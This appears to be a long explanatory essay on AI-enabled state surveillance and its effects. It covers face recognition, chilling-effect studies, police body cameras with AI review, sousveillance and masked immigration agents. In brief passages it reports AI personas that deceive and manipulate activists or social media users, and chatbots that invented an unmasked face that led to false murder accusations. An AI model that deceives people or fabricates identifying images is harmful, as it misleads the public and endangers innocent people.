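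Ball's account of FBI-run AI personas that win the trust of protest groups is explicitly hypothetical, but parts of it already exist as products. 404 Media and *Wired* reported in April 2025 that the company Massive Blue was selling AI personas to American police, and that its sample characters included a protest activist. The reporters found no known arrests resulting from the product. According to Benson and Goldstein, leaked files from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe AI personas that engage with people on social media and try to manipulate them. GoLaxy says it has worked for Chinese intelligence and military bodies. None of this shows that an American agency has used AI to infiltrate a protest group.

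### Crime, terrorism and borders

Governments usually justify these systems as protection against crime and terrorism or as a way to enforce immigration law, and they can point to some successes. In 2020 a Chinese police newspaper reported that Hangzhou's city brain had recognised a fugitive on the street and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. Ryan and colleagues, who recount the case, rely solely on the police account, but it is entirely plausible, since London's cameras have led to more than a thousand arrests in 2026.

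Arrests are the easiest result to count. They show that the software finds people, but not that crime has fallen, and a police force that publishes only its arrests leaves out what the same money could have achieved elsewhere. The effect on terrorism is harder to assess because attacks are rare. American officials struggled to show that the NSA's bulk collection had stopped any. The Chinese government says its policies ended terrorist attacks in Xinjiang, but it also interned perhaps a million people there, so even if the claim is true, the software may not have been needed.

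The best statistical evidence that surveillance achieved anything comes from Beraja and colleagues, who found that it reduced unrest. Police forces in China bought face recognition under programmes with names like "Peaceful City", but they bought more of it after people had protested or made demands of the government.

### Exports and the comparison with democracies

China is the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology, according to Ryan and colleagues. Demand from the police at home helps its companies compete abroad. Beraja and colleagues found that a face recognition company became about three times as likely to start exporting after its first police contract in an area with recent unrest. It also produced about 49 percent more software within two years, including products for ordinary businesses.

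The leaked files show that Geedge has sold its systems to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. Benson and Goldstein worry that China could secretly read the data such systems collect, but they acknowledge that the files contain no evidence of this.

China has also bought foreign technology. Its Golden Shield ran partly on networking equipment from Cisco, an American company that Chinese dissidents later sued. Other suppliers include companies in Germany and Israel, and democracies are keen buyers. In a 2019 survey for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Steven Feldstein found AI surveillance in 51 percent of advanced democracies and 37 percent of closed autocracies. Wealth explains part of that gap, but whether a government owns the technology is still a very poor guide to how it treats its critics.

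Democracies and China differ most clearly in what happens after the software finds someone. The London police publish a log of their errors, and a Londoner they stop by mistake can complain to a newspaper or sue. A Uyghur whom the Xinjiang platform listed in 2017 could do neither. Democracies also tend to publicly debate whom the police may put on a watchlist, whereas the Chinese police treat petitioners as a category to monitor.

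These protections don't cover everyone a democracy watches. Palestinians in the West Bank can't vote in Israel's elections, and the Israeli army can detain them without trial. Migrants in the United States can't vote either, and they can lose their right to stay without being convicted of a crime. In both countries, as in China, the state has used its most intrusive tools on people with little power to object.

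Surveillance tools used on one group may later be used on others. Methods from Xinjiang reached the rest of China within a few years, and ICE's face searches already include millions of American citizens. An officer who points a phone at a crowd to look for migrants also photographs everyone else in it.

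## Do citizens behave differently when AI may be watching?

When an officer films a crowd, some people will leave, some will cover their faces, and others will carry on as before. Larry Ellison predicted that constant recording would put citizens on their best behaviour, but he mentioned only the benefits. If recording reduces crime, it may well also lead people to give up lawful activities, such as reading about terrorism or joining a protest, because they don't know how a watcher would interpret them.

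### Cameras and crime

In *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention*, Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019) combined 40 years of research on whether ordinary closed-circuit television (CCTV) cameras reduce crime. They found a modest but statistically significant fall in crime where there were cameras. The largest and most consistent reductions were in car parks, with good evidence of a fall in residential areas too. They recommend aiming CCTV narrowly at vehicle and property crime, and combining it with other measures.

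This pattern makes sense if cameras work by deterrence. A car thief can look for cameras first and go elsewhere, so cameras may only move some of the crime. Someone who throws a punch outside a pub probably isn't thinking about evidence.

Cameras reduced crime more when people actively monitored them. This is the best reason to expect AI to strengthen the effect, since software can monitor every camera at once. But police forces that pay people to watch screens may also send officers faster, and software that detects a break-in won't deter many burglars if nobody responds. Much of the older research was also weak. Piza and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which more than 55 percent of studies of public surveillance lacked a comparable area without cameras, though later studies have used better methods.

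*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) covers 268 cities between 1997 and 2020. Police forces adopted facial recognition software in different years, so the study could compare trends in cities that already had it with those in cities that didn't. Homicide and other serious violence fell in the cities that adopted it, without an increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent offences. The main weakness is that a city may have made other changes to its policing at about the same time.

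Even if face recognition software did reduce violence, it may not have made anyone behave better. American police have mostly used it to identify suspects after a crime, and violence can fall simply because more violent people are in prison.

Results from live facial recognition cameras in Britain are less encouraging. University of Cambridge researchers examined whether their use in Essex between January and June 2025 affected crime, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause*. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, says the researchers found no noticeable impact during or after a deployment. In Croydon, the Metropolitan Police reported that offences against women and girls fell by 21 percent during its trial of fixed cameras, twice the fall in crime overall, but this figure also lacks a comparison with a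 similar area.

These cameras are a poor test of Ellison's prediction because they only identify people the police already want. A shoplifter who isn't on the watchlist runs no extra risk by stealing in front of a camera. Ellison's system would recognise the theft itself, which would raise everyone's chance of being caught. That might deter far more crime, but none of these studies tested such a system.

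### What people stopped reading

Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 gave researchers an unusual chance to study lawful behaviour, because the public suddenly learned about surveillance that had been going on for years.

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jon Penney examined whether people avoided reading about terrorism on Wikipedia after the disclosures. He chose 48 articles that matched terms the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million, a drop of 19 percent.

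Readership might have been changing anyway, so Penney fitted one trend line to the 17 months before the disclosures and another to the months after them. He then measured the gap between the two lines in June 2013. He left out the article on Hamas because its readership rose sharply during two wars in Gaza. The remaining articles immediately lost just under 25 percent of their views. Their readership had been growing by about 41,000 views a month before the disclosures, and it shrank by about 26,000 a month afterward.

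Some of this drop was unrelated to terrorism, since views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by 15 percent that June. Penney compared 30 of the most sensitive terrorism articles with a group about domestic security agencies, which probably attract similar readers but give them less reason to worry. In his most careful analysis, views fell by 25 percent for the terrorism articles and 7 percent for the security articles, and the 7 percent drop was small enough to be chance.

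The comparison can't rule out other events that affected only the terrorism articles. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent many people to them, and part of the later fall may have been because that interest faded. Readers were also moving from computers to phones. *Recent research* (2017), in Wikipedia's community newspaper The Signpost, notes that combined counts for both devices go back only to 2015. But if Penney's figures missed people who had switched, the security articles should have lost readers in the same way.

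Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring online activity. The average answer was 2.62, slightly below the midpoint of a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). This suggests that surveillance puts off a minority of readers, which is consistent with the fall in views.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller effect on Google searches. They also used the Department of Homeland Security's list, asked people to rate how sensitive the terms were, and used popular searches for comparison. According to Penney, searches for sensitive terms fell 5 percent after June 2013. He considers Wikipedia's page counts more informative than Google Trends, which publishes data on what people search for.

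A fall of 5 or even 20 percent is more significant than it sounds, because these people were avoiding an encyclopedia or a search engine when using it broke no law and was very unlikely to get them into trouble. They changed their behaviour only after they heard about the surveillance, so a government has a reason to publicise its surveillance if it wants obedience, and to keep it secret if it wants information.

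### Whether a person or a machine is watching

People may react differently when they expect a machine, rather than a human, to judge them. Schlund and Zitek (2024) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*.

In one of them, 157 students worked in groups on video calls to think of themes for a theme park. The researchers told some groups that a research assistant was monitoring them and others that an AI was. The "AI Technology Feed" in the call was actually an account the researchers had created. After three minutes, every group received a message saying that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Each student then had five minutes to invent attractions alone.

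Students who believed an AI was monitoring them came up with 6.1 attractions on average, compared with 8.4 for the others. When invited to comment on the study, 31 percent of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with 7 percent of those with a human monitor.

The conditions differed in other ways, though. The assistant left the call and came back to deliver the message aloud, while the AI account stayed throughout and sent it in writing. Schlund and Zitek removed these differences in a repeat with 117 participants. The gap narrowed to 6.2 attractions against 7.7, and 12 percent of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with nobody in the human-monitored group. The AI group also felt it had less autonomy.

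Schlund and Zitek interpret the students' weaker performance as a form of resistance, but nerves could just as well have caused it. The students' sense of lost autonomy helped explain their criticism but not their lower output.

One likely reason for the difference is that people doubt a machine will understand context. Schlund and Zitek quote a student who had taken exams monitored by AI: "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now". She was trying to avoid innocent movements that the software might mistake for cheating. This suggests that less accurate surveillance could have a stronger chilling effect, because people who have done nothing wrong can't rely on the system to recognise that.

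People's reactions also depend on the purpose of the monitoring. In the largest experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. They expected less autonomy under an algorithm than under a human when the aim was to evaluate them, but the gap disappeared when the aim was to help them improve. People have good reason to react differently to a navigation app and a police camera, even if both track the same journey.

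The experiments show that people dislike AI monitors more than human ones, but they don't show whether either kind improves behavior, because none included an unmonitored group. The sessions were also short, and participants could complain without risking arrest, so the results may not apply to people who fear the police.

### What people tell a chatbot

A chatbot conversation about abortion may reveal more than a web search would, including who is pregnant and what she plans to do. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports interviews with women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Nine worried that the government could access such conversations. One imagined officials finding out that somebody in Texas, where abortion is almost entirely illegal, was looking up information about it. The interviews are good evidence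 that some users are afraid, but they don't show how many kept their questions to themselves.

AI companies also sometimes contact the police without being asked. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo et al., 2026) describes the case of a Florida woman who told Anthropic's Claude in September 2026 that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic detected the messages and alerted the authorities, who arrested her for making written threats.

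An AI company's silence about a user can be worse than reporting them. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. The following February, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

Cheon and colleagues examined 27 public documents from six large American AI companies to see what users could learn about these decisions. No company disclosed the specific facts that would lead it to report someone, or whether it would tell the user afterwards. The documents don't show how carefully the companies make such decisions in practice, but users have to guess what would get them reported, much as Bentham's prisoners had to guess whether anyone was in the lodge. Someone with violent thoughts might therefore not mention them to a chatbot, even if they would never act on them and want help.

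There is little direct evidence of how people change their speech when software records it. *I, Robot?* (2025) includes the diary of a researcher who logged everyday conversations for seven months to build a personalised AI communication aid. In the first two weeks, the researcher increasingly avoided words, phrases and tones they would normally have used freely. Even talking to a close friend late at night felt different when the words would be kept as text. The diary covers only one person, who was looking for such changes. But the researcher faced no threat of punishment, so knowing about the recording seems to have been enough to change how they spoke.

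A stronger test would be to tell a randomly chosen group of chatbot users that the police could read their conversations, and compare their questions with those of users who were not told.

### Breaking the rules unseen

The 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier's website, argues that this caution harms more than the individuals who keep quiet. Its examples are same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana use, which were both once illegal and widely considered immoral. Over several decades, more people came to accept them while they were still illegal, and eventually the law changed. The essay argues that this required people who were willing to break the law and show others that the prevailing morality could change, and that nobody could start this process if AI noticed and punished every offence.

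The essay describes a hypothetical system like a speed camera for every rule, which would identify offenders and fine them immediately. An early example is Lao Duan, a Chinese man who lost his job and couldn't repay his loans, so the authorities blacklisted him. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised him at a major crossing, and an electronic billboard displayed his face, name and identity number with a message calling him untrustworthy.

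Surveillance would not necessarily stop people from breaking the rules openly. Many women in Tehran go out without a headscarf despite the cameras and automatic warnings, and they may change other people's views because everyone can see them. But breaking the rules openly is much safer once thousands of people are doing it. The first few usually need somewhere private to meet and find out that others share their views.

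Strict enforcement might speed up the repeal of an unpopular law. If the police fined every marijuana smoker in a country, millions of voters and their families would want the law changed. Gay men in the 1950s had no such protection, because they were few and most people disapproved of them. The essay's argument is therefore strongest for small groups that the majority dislikes.

Privacy has also protected conduct that society was right to stop tolerating. Violence within families long went unpunished partly because it happened in private, and progress against it has depended on exposing it. The essay's claim that surveillance could make social progress "impossible" goes too far. Surveillance would more plausibly make change slower, and much more dangerous for the people who start it.

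### What fades and what lasts

People may get used to AI surveillance, as they have to cameras. Britain went from about 100 CCTV systems in 1990 to more than four million within two decades, according to figures that Piza and colleagues cite. Some scholars now call CCTV a "banal good", a part of everyday life that the public takes for granted.

If people forget about a camera, they will probably act more naturally in front of it, but it will also stop deterring them from crime. A state that wants its citizens to behave well has to keep reminding them that it is watching, and automatic fines would do this very effectively.

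Many people also approve of surveillance. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* (June 2026), Mark Rowley, the head of the force, said that around 80 percent of Londoners supported its use of facial recognition. That may be true, but supporters may not know much about the technology. Policing Insight reports that in a survey in England and Wales, only about 10 percent of people felt confident that they knew a lot about how and when it was used.

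Approval also depends on whom the police are watching. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that almost 80 percent of survey respondents supported using number-plate readers to follow a vehicle suspected of involvement in a crime, but less than 30 percent supported using them to identify the owners of cars at polling places. Nearly 70 percent supported tracking the phone of someone who seemed likely to commit a crime, but more people opposed than supported tracking phones at protests. The same equipment can serve both purposes, so people who approve of it for catching criminals may also be enabling uses they reject.

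Some chilling effects fade quickly. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that searches for terms that might look suspicious returned to normal within a few months of the Snowden disclosures. Readership of Wikipedia articles about terrorism took longer to recover, if it did. It was still declining when Penney's figures end in August 2014, 14 months after the disclosures.

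The effects of the Stasi lasted much longer. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) examined whether East Germans who had lived among more informers still differed from others in the two decades after reunification. Simply comparing counties could be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already hostile. The study therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border, because the Stasi's district offices had their own recruitment strategies but the districts had no power to make laws. It classified people by where they had lived in 1989, even if they moved later.

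They estimated the effect of raising the number of informers per resident by one standard deviation, or a little over a third of the average:

- Trust in strangers was 0.1 standard deviations lower.
- The probability that someone intended to vote was 4.5 percentage points lower.
- People with jobs earned about 84 euros less a month.
- People spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed.

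The damage to trust and political engagement appeared before the economic damage. Lower education seems to explain much of the lost income, perhaps because people who trust others less also invest less in their future.

The main weakness is that the counties may have differed before the Stasi existed. Lichter and colleagues checked records from the 1920s and 1930s, including voter turnout and unemployment, and found no clear differences. But with only 102 observations, the check was too imprecise to rule out earlier differences as large as some of the later effects.

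It is also unclear whether AI surveillance would do the same kind of damage. The Stasi's informers were often colleagues, neighbours or friends, so people had reason to distrust one another. Someone who learns that software reads every message may stop trusting the government or the phone company but still trust the friend who receives the message. That would change if the technology also turned people into informers, as Iran's Nazer app does by letting members of the public report women for uncovered hair. AI personas that join private groups could do similar harm by giving activists reason to suspect every newcomer.

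## Does constant recording make police behave better?

Larry Ellison expected constant recording to make both the police and the public behave better. Researchers have tested his prediction about the police much more thoroughly, because police forces bought body cameras in large numbers in the 2010s and often issued them to some officers before others.

### A camera that never stops

Most body cameras keep a recording only after the officer starts one, but the camera Ellison described films the whole shift. It costs $70 and has two lenses on a vest, connected to the officer's smartphone, which sends the video to headquarters. AI monitors the video except when an officer asks for privacy. Even then, "we don't really turn it off", Ellison said in the remarks that 404 Media published, though only a court could open that part of the recording.

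The design deals with officers switching off their cameras when they shouldn't, which happens often. But it creates a new problem because, as Police1 pointed out, many departments let members of the public ask an officer to stop filming. A woman describing a rape in her own bedroom might well ask, and the officer would have to refuse or mislead her.

The officers in the Memphis killing carried on even though body cameras and a police camera on a pole were filming them, yet Ellison said that such a killing couldn't happen under his system. *Larry Ellison predicts rise of the modern surveillance state* (Hetzner, 2024) describes another case, in which a Miami-Dade officer used excessive force on the football player Tyreek Hill while other officers' cameras were running. The cameras didn't deter the officer, but the department suspended him after seeing the footage.

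Ellison could reply that nobody was watching either event live. Most body camera trials have tested a weaker arrangement, in which officers know only that someone might watch the video later.

### What the trials found

The first randomised trial took place in Rialto, a Californian city with just over 50 frontline officers. Over a year, researchers randomly assigned nearly 1,000 shifts to be worked with or without cameras. Officers used force about half as often on shifts with cameras. Complaints fell by about 90 percent from the previous year, but this comparison was not randomised, so something other than the cameras may have caused the drop.

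*Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) reports on ten trials that followed the same model and involved 2,122 officers. On average, the cameras had no effect on the use of force. Under the rules, officers had to start recording as soon as they got out of the car and tell people about the camera, with a few agreed exceptions such as meetings with informants. Many officers didn't follow these rules, and the results differed according to what they did instead.

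| What officers did | Trials | Use of force in camera shifts, compared with other shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded every encounter, as the rules required | 3 | 37% lower |
| Chose when to record in camera shifts, but followed the rules in the others | 3 | 71% higher |
| Chose for themselves in both kinds of shift | 4 | No difference |

The 71 percent increase is hard to explain. An officer who starts recording in the middle of an argument may inflame it. The figures also come from officers' own reports, and officers may report force more carefully when there is a video of it. Ariel and colleagues randomly assigned the shifts, but each department decided how strictly to apply the rules. A department that makes officers record everything may be strict in other ways too, so the table doesn't prove that the choice of when to record caused the difference.

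The largest trial was in Washington, D.C. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, by Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, compared 1,189 officers randomly assigned cameras with 1,035 who had none, for at least seven months. The officers with cameras used force more often, by an estimated 74 incidents per 1,000 officers a year. The margin of error runs from about 100 fewer incidents to 245 more, so the cameras had no detectable effect on the use of force. They had no detectable effect on complaints or arrests for disorderly conduct either.

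Lum, Koper and colleagues combined 30 studies in *Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (2020), written for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of social research. Officers with cameras used force 6.8 percent less often, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 20 percent fall to an 8 percent rise. Complaints against officers fell by a statistically significant 16.6 percent. It is unclear whether officers were treating people better, because some people may have decided not to complain when the video would also show their own behavior.

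### Why the results differ

A camera can't deter an officer who has turned it off. Lum and colleagues also found signs that cameras work better when officers have little choice about recording. But officers in Washington used no less force, even though they mostly followed the recording rules. On 98 percent of days in 2016, the department had at least one video for every call that an officer with a camera attended.

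The trials may have missed some of the cameras' effect. In Washington, officers with and without cameras attended about a third of calls together, so a camera on one officer may have restrained another. Lum and colleagues thought this problem probably affected 24 of the 30 studies they reviewed. But if it had hidden a large effect in Washington, force should have fallen across the whole department after the cameras arrived, and Yokum and colleagues found no such fall. They also checked whether bystanders' phones had already made officers careful by looking at the use of force at night, when fewer people are filming, and found no effect then either.

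404 Media's explanation is that officers who commit brutality on camera often face no severe consequences. This fits deterrence theory, under which recording deters misconduct only if it makes punishment more likely. Officers in a force as small as Rialto's may have believed that the chief would see their videos, but officers in a large city have much less reason to think so.

These trials provide little evidence about cameras that officers can't switch off, because even the most obedient officers filmed little of their day. Officers with cameras in Washington each uploaded about 665 videos a year, averaging a little over 11 minutes. That is about 122 hours per officer, or roughly 7 percent of a full-time working year.

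### São Paulo's continuous cameras

The closest thing to a test of Ellison's camera comes from Brazil. In 2021 the military police of São Paulo state, who do ordinary patrol work, began equipping officers with cameras that recorded throughout their shifts. Deaths caused by the police fell by 63 percent in the first year, according to the Omega Research Foundation's *Police lethality rises in São Paulo amid declining support for Body-Worn Cameras* (2025), which cautions against attributing the whole fall to the cameras.

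Officers also did more of their paperwork. *Body cameras on police uniforms*, from the Brazilian university FGV, reports that the cameras increased the number of incidents officers recorded by 12 percent and doubled domestic violence records. Domestic violence itself is unlikely to have doubled. Officers probably found it harder to leave without writing a report when they knew the camera had filmed a frightened wife.

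The police had spent at least eight years preparing for the cameras, but political support for them didn't last. In May 2024 about 10,000 cameras were still recording continuously, but the state government was seeking replacements that officers would have to turn on, according to *Governor Tarcisio grants control of body cameras to police officers* (2024). A central unit would be able to start recording remotely if it noticed an officer breaking the rules. Daniel Edler, a researcher at the University of São Paulo, said the change would turn a tool for monitoring the use of force into "an operational tool for the police".

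Killings by the police had begun to rise again while the cameras were still recording continuously. The Omega Research Foundation blames the rise on weaker political will and weaker institutions. If that is right, continuous recording can help a government that wants to restrain its police, but it can't make up for a government that doesn't.

In an earlier trial in Rio de Janeiro, officers refused to record. They used their cameras as required about 40 percent of the time at first and less than 5 percent by August 2016, according to Scientia. Resistance was strongest among officers with a history of injuring civilians. A camera that officers couldn't switch off would solve that problem, but it couldn't make them do their jobs, and the Rio officers with cameras also stopped doing some basic police work.

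### Software that watches the footage

Almost nobody watches the videos that police already have. Axon, the largest American supplier of body cameras, stores more than 100 petabytes of footage, or over 5,000 years of high-definition video, according to ProPublica. If all 2,224 officers in the Washington trial had filmed at the same rate, the department would have needed about 150 full-time staff to watch everything, and with Ellison's cameras it would need one for every officer.

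Software is far cheaper. At the price Dwarkesh Patel assumed for American cameras, using a model to process one frame a second for an officer's working year would cost about $650.

Researchers at Stanford University used AI to help analyse nearly 600 traffic stops by police in Oakland, California. Their model could predict from roughly the first 45 words an officer spoke whether the stop would end with the driver handcuffed, searched or arrested, according to WBHM's *Human reviewers can’t keep up with police bodycam videos*. Stops were more likely to escalate when the officer began with orders instead of a reason. The orders may not have caused the escalation, since an officer who already means to arrest a driver will probably start with an order.

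*Body-Worn Camera Research* reports that the same group found Oakland officers explained their reasons more often after training. Language analysis can therefore show whether a reform has changed what officers say, even if no officer is disciplined.

In New York, a court-approved study used AI to check whether police were obeying the law. Officers with no other legal ground for a search need the person's voluntary consent. Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2026), in *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?*, found that the word "search" came up in only about 46 percent of encounters where officers sought consent. Officers used all three elements of the recommended wording in 3.2 percent. The researchers also trained models to recognise stops that legally require reasonable suspicion. These models were right in about 72 to 91 percent of cases, according to the University of Michigan's *AI analysis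 of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities*. The researchers concluded that the models would probably uncover large numbers of stops that officers had never reported. Because the models are wrong in at least one case in eleven, they shouldn't be used to decide whom to punish, but they can help human reviewers choose which stops to examine.

These studies analysed old footage. Other researchers have tested whether officers behave differently when they know that software is reviewing them. The software, made by the Chicago company Truleo, transcribes body-camera audio, flags things like insults and threats, and rates how professional each officer was.

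*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports randomised trials in two large American agencies. In the agency under a consent decree (a court-enforced agreement to reform), officers had significantly fewer encounters that fell below the professional standard. In the other agency, which had no outside supervision, officers had more encounters that the software rated highly professional. WBHM identifies the agencies as the police in Aurora, Colorado, and the sheriff's office in Richland County, South Carolina. Among 220 Aurora officers, incidents of profanity, insults and threats fell by 57 percent in six months, according to The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*.

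A smaller trial had weaker results. *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* covers two police departments in Arizona over six months. Officers under review received more high ratings for professionalism, but the difference could have been due to chance. Use of force fell significantly in one department. When the researchers combined the departments, the result depended on how they corrected for testing many outcomes.

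The ratings are an awkward measure because officers can learn what the software rewards. Truleo gives credit for explanations of more than 25 words, and some officers told the researchers that they were deliberately following its criteria. Ian Adams, who led the Aurora and Richland study, wondered whether it matters if an officer's attitude hasn't changed. It may matter little to a driver who gets an explanation instead of an insult, but it would matter if officers learned to be polite while carrying out the same unlawful searches. Software that relies on sound could also miss a beating during which people say little.

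The evidence that AI review improves how officers speak is therefore stronger than the evidence that cameras alone do, but there is still little evidence on whether it changes how often they use force. None of these trials tested Ellison's full system, in which software watches live video and a supervisor can intervene.

### Who gets the alerts

In January 2023 a Seattle police car killed Jaahnavi Kandula, a 23-year-old student. Daniel Auderer, the police union's vice-president, did not realise his body camera was on when he later laughed about her death on the phone to the union's president, Mike Solan, and said she had "limited value". The department was then using Truleo, software that marks recordings containing certain words, including "dead".

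Less than two weeks later, Solan learned that the department was using the software. He complained to the police chief, and by his account the department ended the contract the same day. Open Vallejo's *Seattle police ended body camera analysis* (2023) describes these events using public records. The records don't show that Solan was trying to hide the call, and the department said it ended the contract because of news coverage of civil liberties concerns. A police employee found the video anyway during ordinary work. But the chief, who received the software's reports, could also cancel it under pressure from the people it monitored.

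The union has a better argument than this episode suggests. Solan told GeekWire that the department had never negotiated the monitoring and that the monitoring broke the union's contract. He has also said he isn't against the software in principle. Officers may reasonably worry that a supervisor with a grudge could search thousands of hours of video for one swear word. Constant monitoring may also make officers behave stiffly, as it did the student who sat like a mannequin during her exams.

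Some police unions have won broad protections for officers. Philadelphia's police department, for example, bars supervisors from disciplining officers over anything they find in a spot check of video. Truleo's co-founder told ProPublica that most of its customers won't publish the software's findings, because of pressure from unions and from their own managers. Aurora let its contract lapse in March 2024, before the researchers' results came out.

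The public also has reason to be cautious, because police cameras point at citizens. Denver7's *ACLU Colorado opposes AI review of Aurora PD body camera video* reports that the American Civil Liberties Union's Colorado branch opposed the Aurora contract, arguing that the software could be used against civilians. For example, a program that can find officers swearing can also find the people who swore at them.

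Sending the findings to someone outside the police would help. The New York researchers worked with the approval of a federal court that had already found the department's stops unconstitutional, so the chief couldn't cancel the study just because he disliked its findings. Defence lawyers can use the same tools. In Wisconsin, AI helped find evidence in 40 hours of police video, and a defence team used that evidence to ask a court to dismiss a case for bad faith, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI was supposed to make police bodycams better. What happened?* (2024).

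### Brin's two cities

The American science fiction writer and physicist David Brin proposed a more radical answer in *The Transparent Society* (1998), letting everyone see everything. Brin describes two cities of the near future with cameras on every lamppost and almost no street crime. In one, only the police can see the pictures, while in the other any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters.

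Brin argued that cameras would spread whatever the law said, and that privacy laws would mostly stop ordinary people from watching, since the rich and powerful would find ways to continue. He therefore wanted citizens to demand the power to watch them in return. He also thought that this would protect some privacy, because people who spy on others would be caught. Similarly, diners rarely stare at the next table, partly because everyone would see them staring.

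Steve Mann, a Canadian engineer who began building wearable computers decades before smartphones, used the word "sousveillance", from the French for "below", to describe people recording the officials who govern them. He also filmed businesses. He walked into shops that had ceiling cameras while visibly wearing his own, and noted how the staff reacted. They often objected to being filmed, even though the shops filmed every customer.

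Bruce Schneier replied to Brin in 2008, in *The Myth of the 'Transparent Society'*, that being able to watch each other doesn't make two people equally powerful. A police officer who learns your name can search databases for it, open a file on you or put you on a watchlist. You can ask for the officer's name too, but you can do little with it. Brin's best answer is that citizens can get help by taking a video to a newspaper, a court or a rival politician. The murder conviction of the officer who killed George Floyd in Minneapolis in 2020 depended heavily on a teenager's phone video.

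So the disagreement is partly about whether anyone with power over the police will act on citizens' recordings. AI makes this question more important because it helps officials use a face or a name much more than it helps passers-by.

### Filming masked immigration agents

In 2025 and 2026, US immigration agents began covering their faces on many operations, often without showing a name or number, while ICE's face recognition app let them identify people on the street. People followed the agents, filmed them with phones and shared the agents' locations. The Department of Homeland Security called posting these videos "doxxing", which means publishing someone's personal details so that others can harass them.

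The agents have a serious case against being identified. Anyone who knows an agent's name can find the family's home address within minutes, through the same data brokers that sell to the government. In September 2025 prosecutors charged three women with following an ICE agent home in Los Angeles, broadcasting the journey online and revealing the address. That month a gunman fired on an ICE office in Dallas and killed two detainees. According to the FBI, he had meant to terrorise agents and had looked up apps that track them. About a week later, Apple removed the best-known of these apps, ICEBlock, at the Justice Department's request.

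The size of the danger is harder to establish. Homeland Security counted 79 assaults on ICE officers between late January and the end of June 2025, compared with 10 in the same months of 2024, and called this a rise of nearly 700 percent. Colorado Public Radio found in court records that charges for assaulting federal officers had risen by about 25 percent by mid-September. The two figures cover different groups of officers, and many assaults never lead to charges. Agents were also making far more arrests than the year before, so some increase was likely whether or not they wore masks.

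When masked men in an unmarked car grab someone, that person can't tell whether they are officers or kidnappers. The FBI has warned of criminals posing as immigration agents.

Filming proved useful in Minneapolis in January 2026, when federal agents shot and killed two American citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti. Homeland Security said that Pretti had approached agents with a handgun. Bystanders' videos showed that he was holding a phone and that an agent took his gun before the shooting began. Without the videos, the public would have had little besides the department's account. Within ten days of Pretti's death, the department announced that all its field officers in Minneapolis would get body cameras.

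The events after Good's death support Schneier. Several people had filmed the shooting, millions could watch the video, and reporters soon named the agent. But Minnesota's investigators said that the FBI had shut them out of the case and denied them access to the evidence, including the car.

AI also made the search for the agent worse. People asked chatbots to remove the mask from a picture of him, and the software generated a made-up face because the picture didn't show what was under the mask. The false portrait spread online with the name Steve Grove. Strangers accused several men with that name of killing her, including the publisher of Minneapolis's main newspaper, though none of them had anything to do with the shooting. People can at least sue a police force that makes a mistake like this, but often nobody can be held responsible for a rumour.

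A visible badge number would address much of the agents' argument, because an investigator could use it to identify an officer but a stranger couldn't use it to find the officer's house. In 2025, California passed a law requiring officers to display a name or number, along with a ban on most masks. In February 2026, a federal judge blocked the mask ban for federal agents because it exempted the state's own police, but let the identification rule stand for the time being. Only the agency knows whose number it is, so a number is useful only if someone can make the agency name the officer.

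## Would AI surveillance limit itself?

Identifying an officer by badge number does little if nobody can hold the agency accountable. But surveillance by such an agency might still limit itself. The agency may have too few people to act on what its software finds, and false alarms may overwhelm its investigators. Surveillance may also frighten citizens into hiding what the agency wants to know. Officials may dislike a system that records them too, and opponents may learn to avoid detection.

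If any of these limits is strong enough, the warnings of a real "1984" are exaggerated, even for countries without free elections. But a limit that holds for the AI of late 2026 might not hold for the powerful AI that Amodei expects.

### Who does the work

China still needs many people to watch its population, according to Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College. For his book *The Sentinel State* (2024), he read yearbooks in which Chinese local governments describe their achievements and sometimes let slip how many people they watch. He told China Leadership Monitor that the backbone of the system is "labor and organization", although technology has made it much more capable.

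The secret police are few relative to the population. The main domestic security agency probably has about 100,000 agents, according to The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024). The Stasi had nearly as many staff for a population almost 90 times smaller. Ordinary citizens do much of the remaining surveillance. Pei estimates that 10 to 15 million people serve as general informants, mostly unpaid, and the police recruit others for more specialised work. In one province, about 40 percent of the police's own spies watched places such as stations and libraries, and 10 percent infiltrated criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches.

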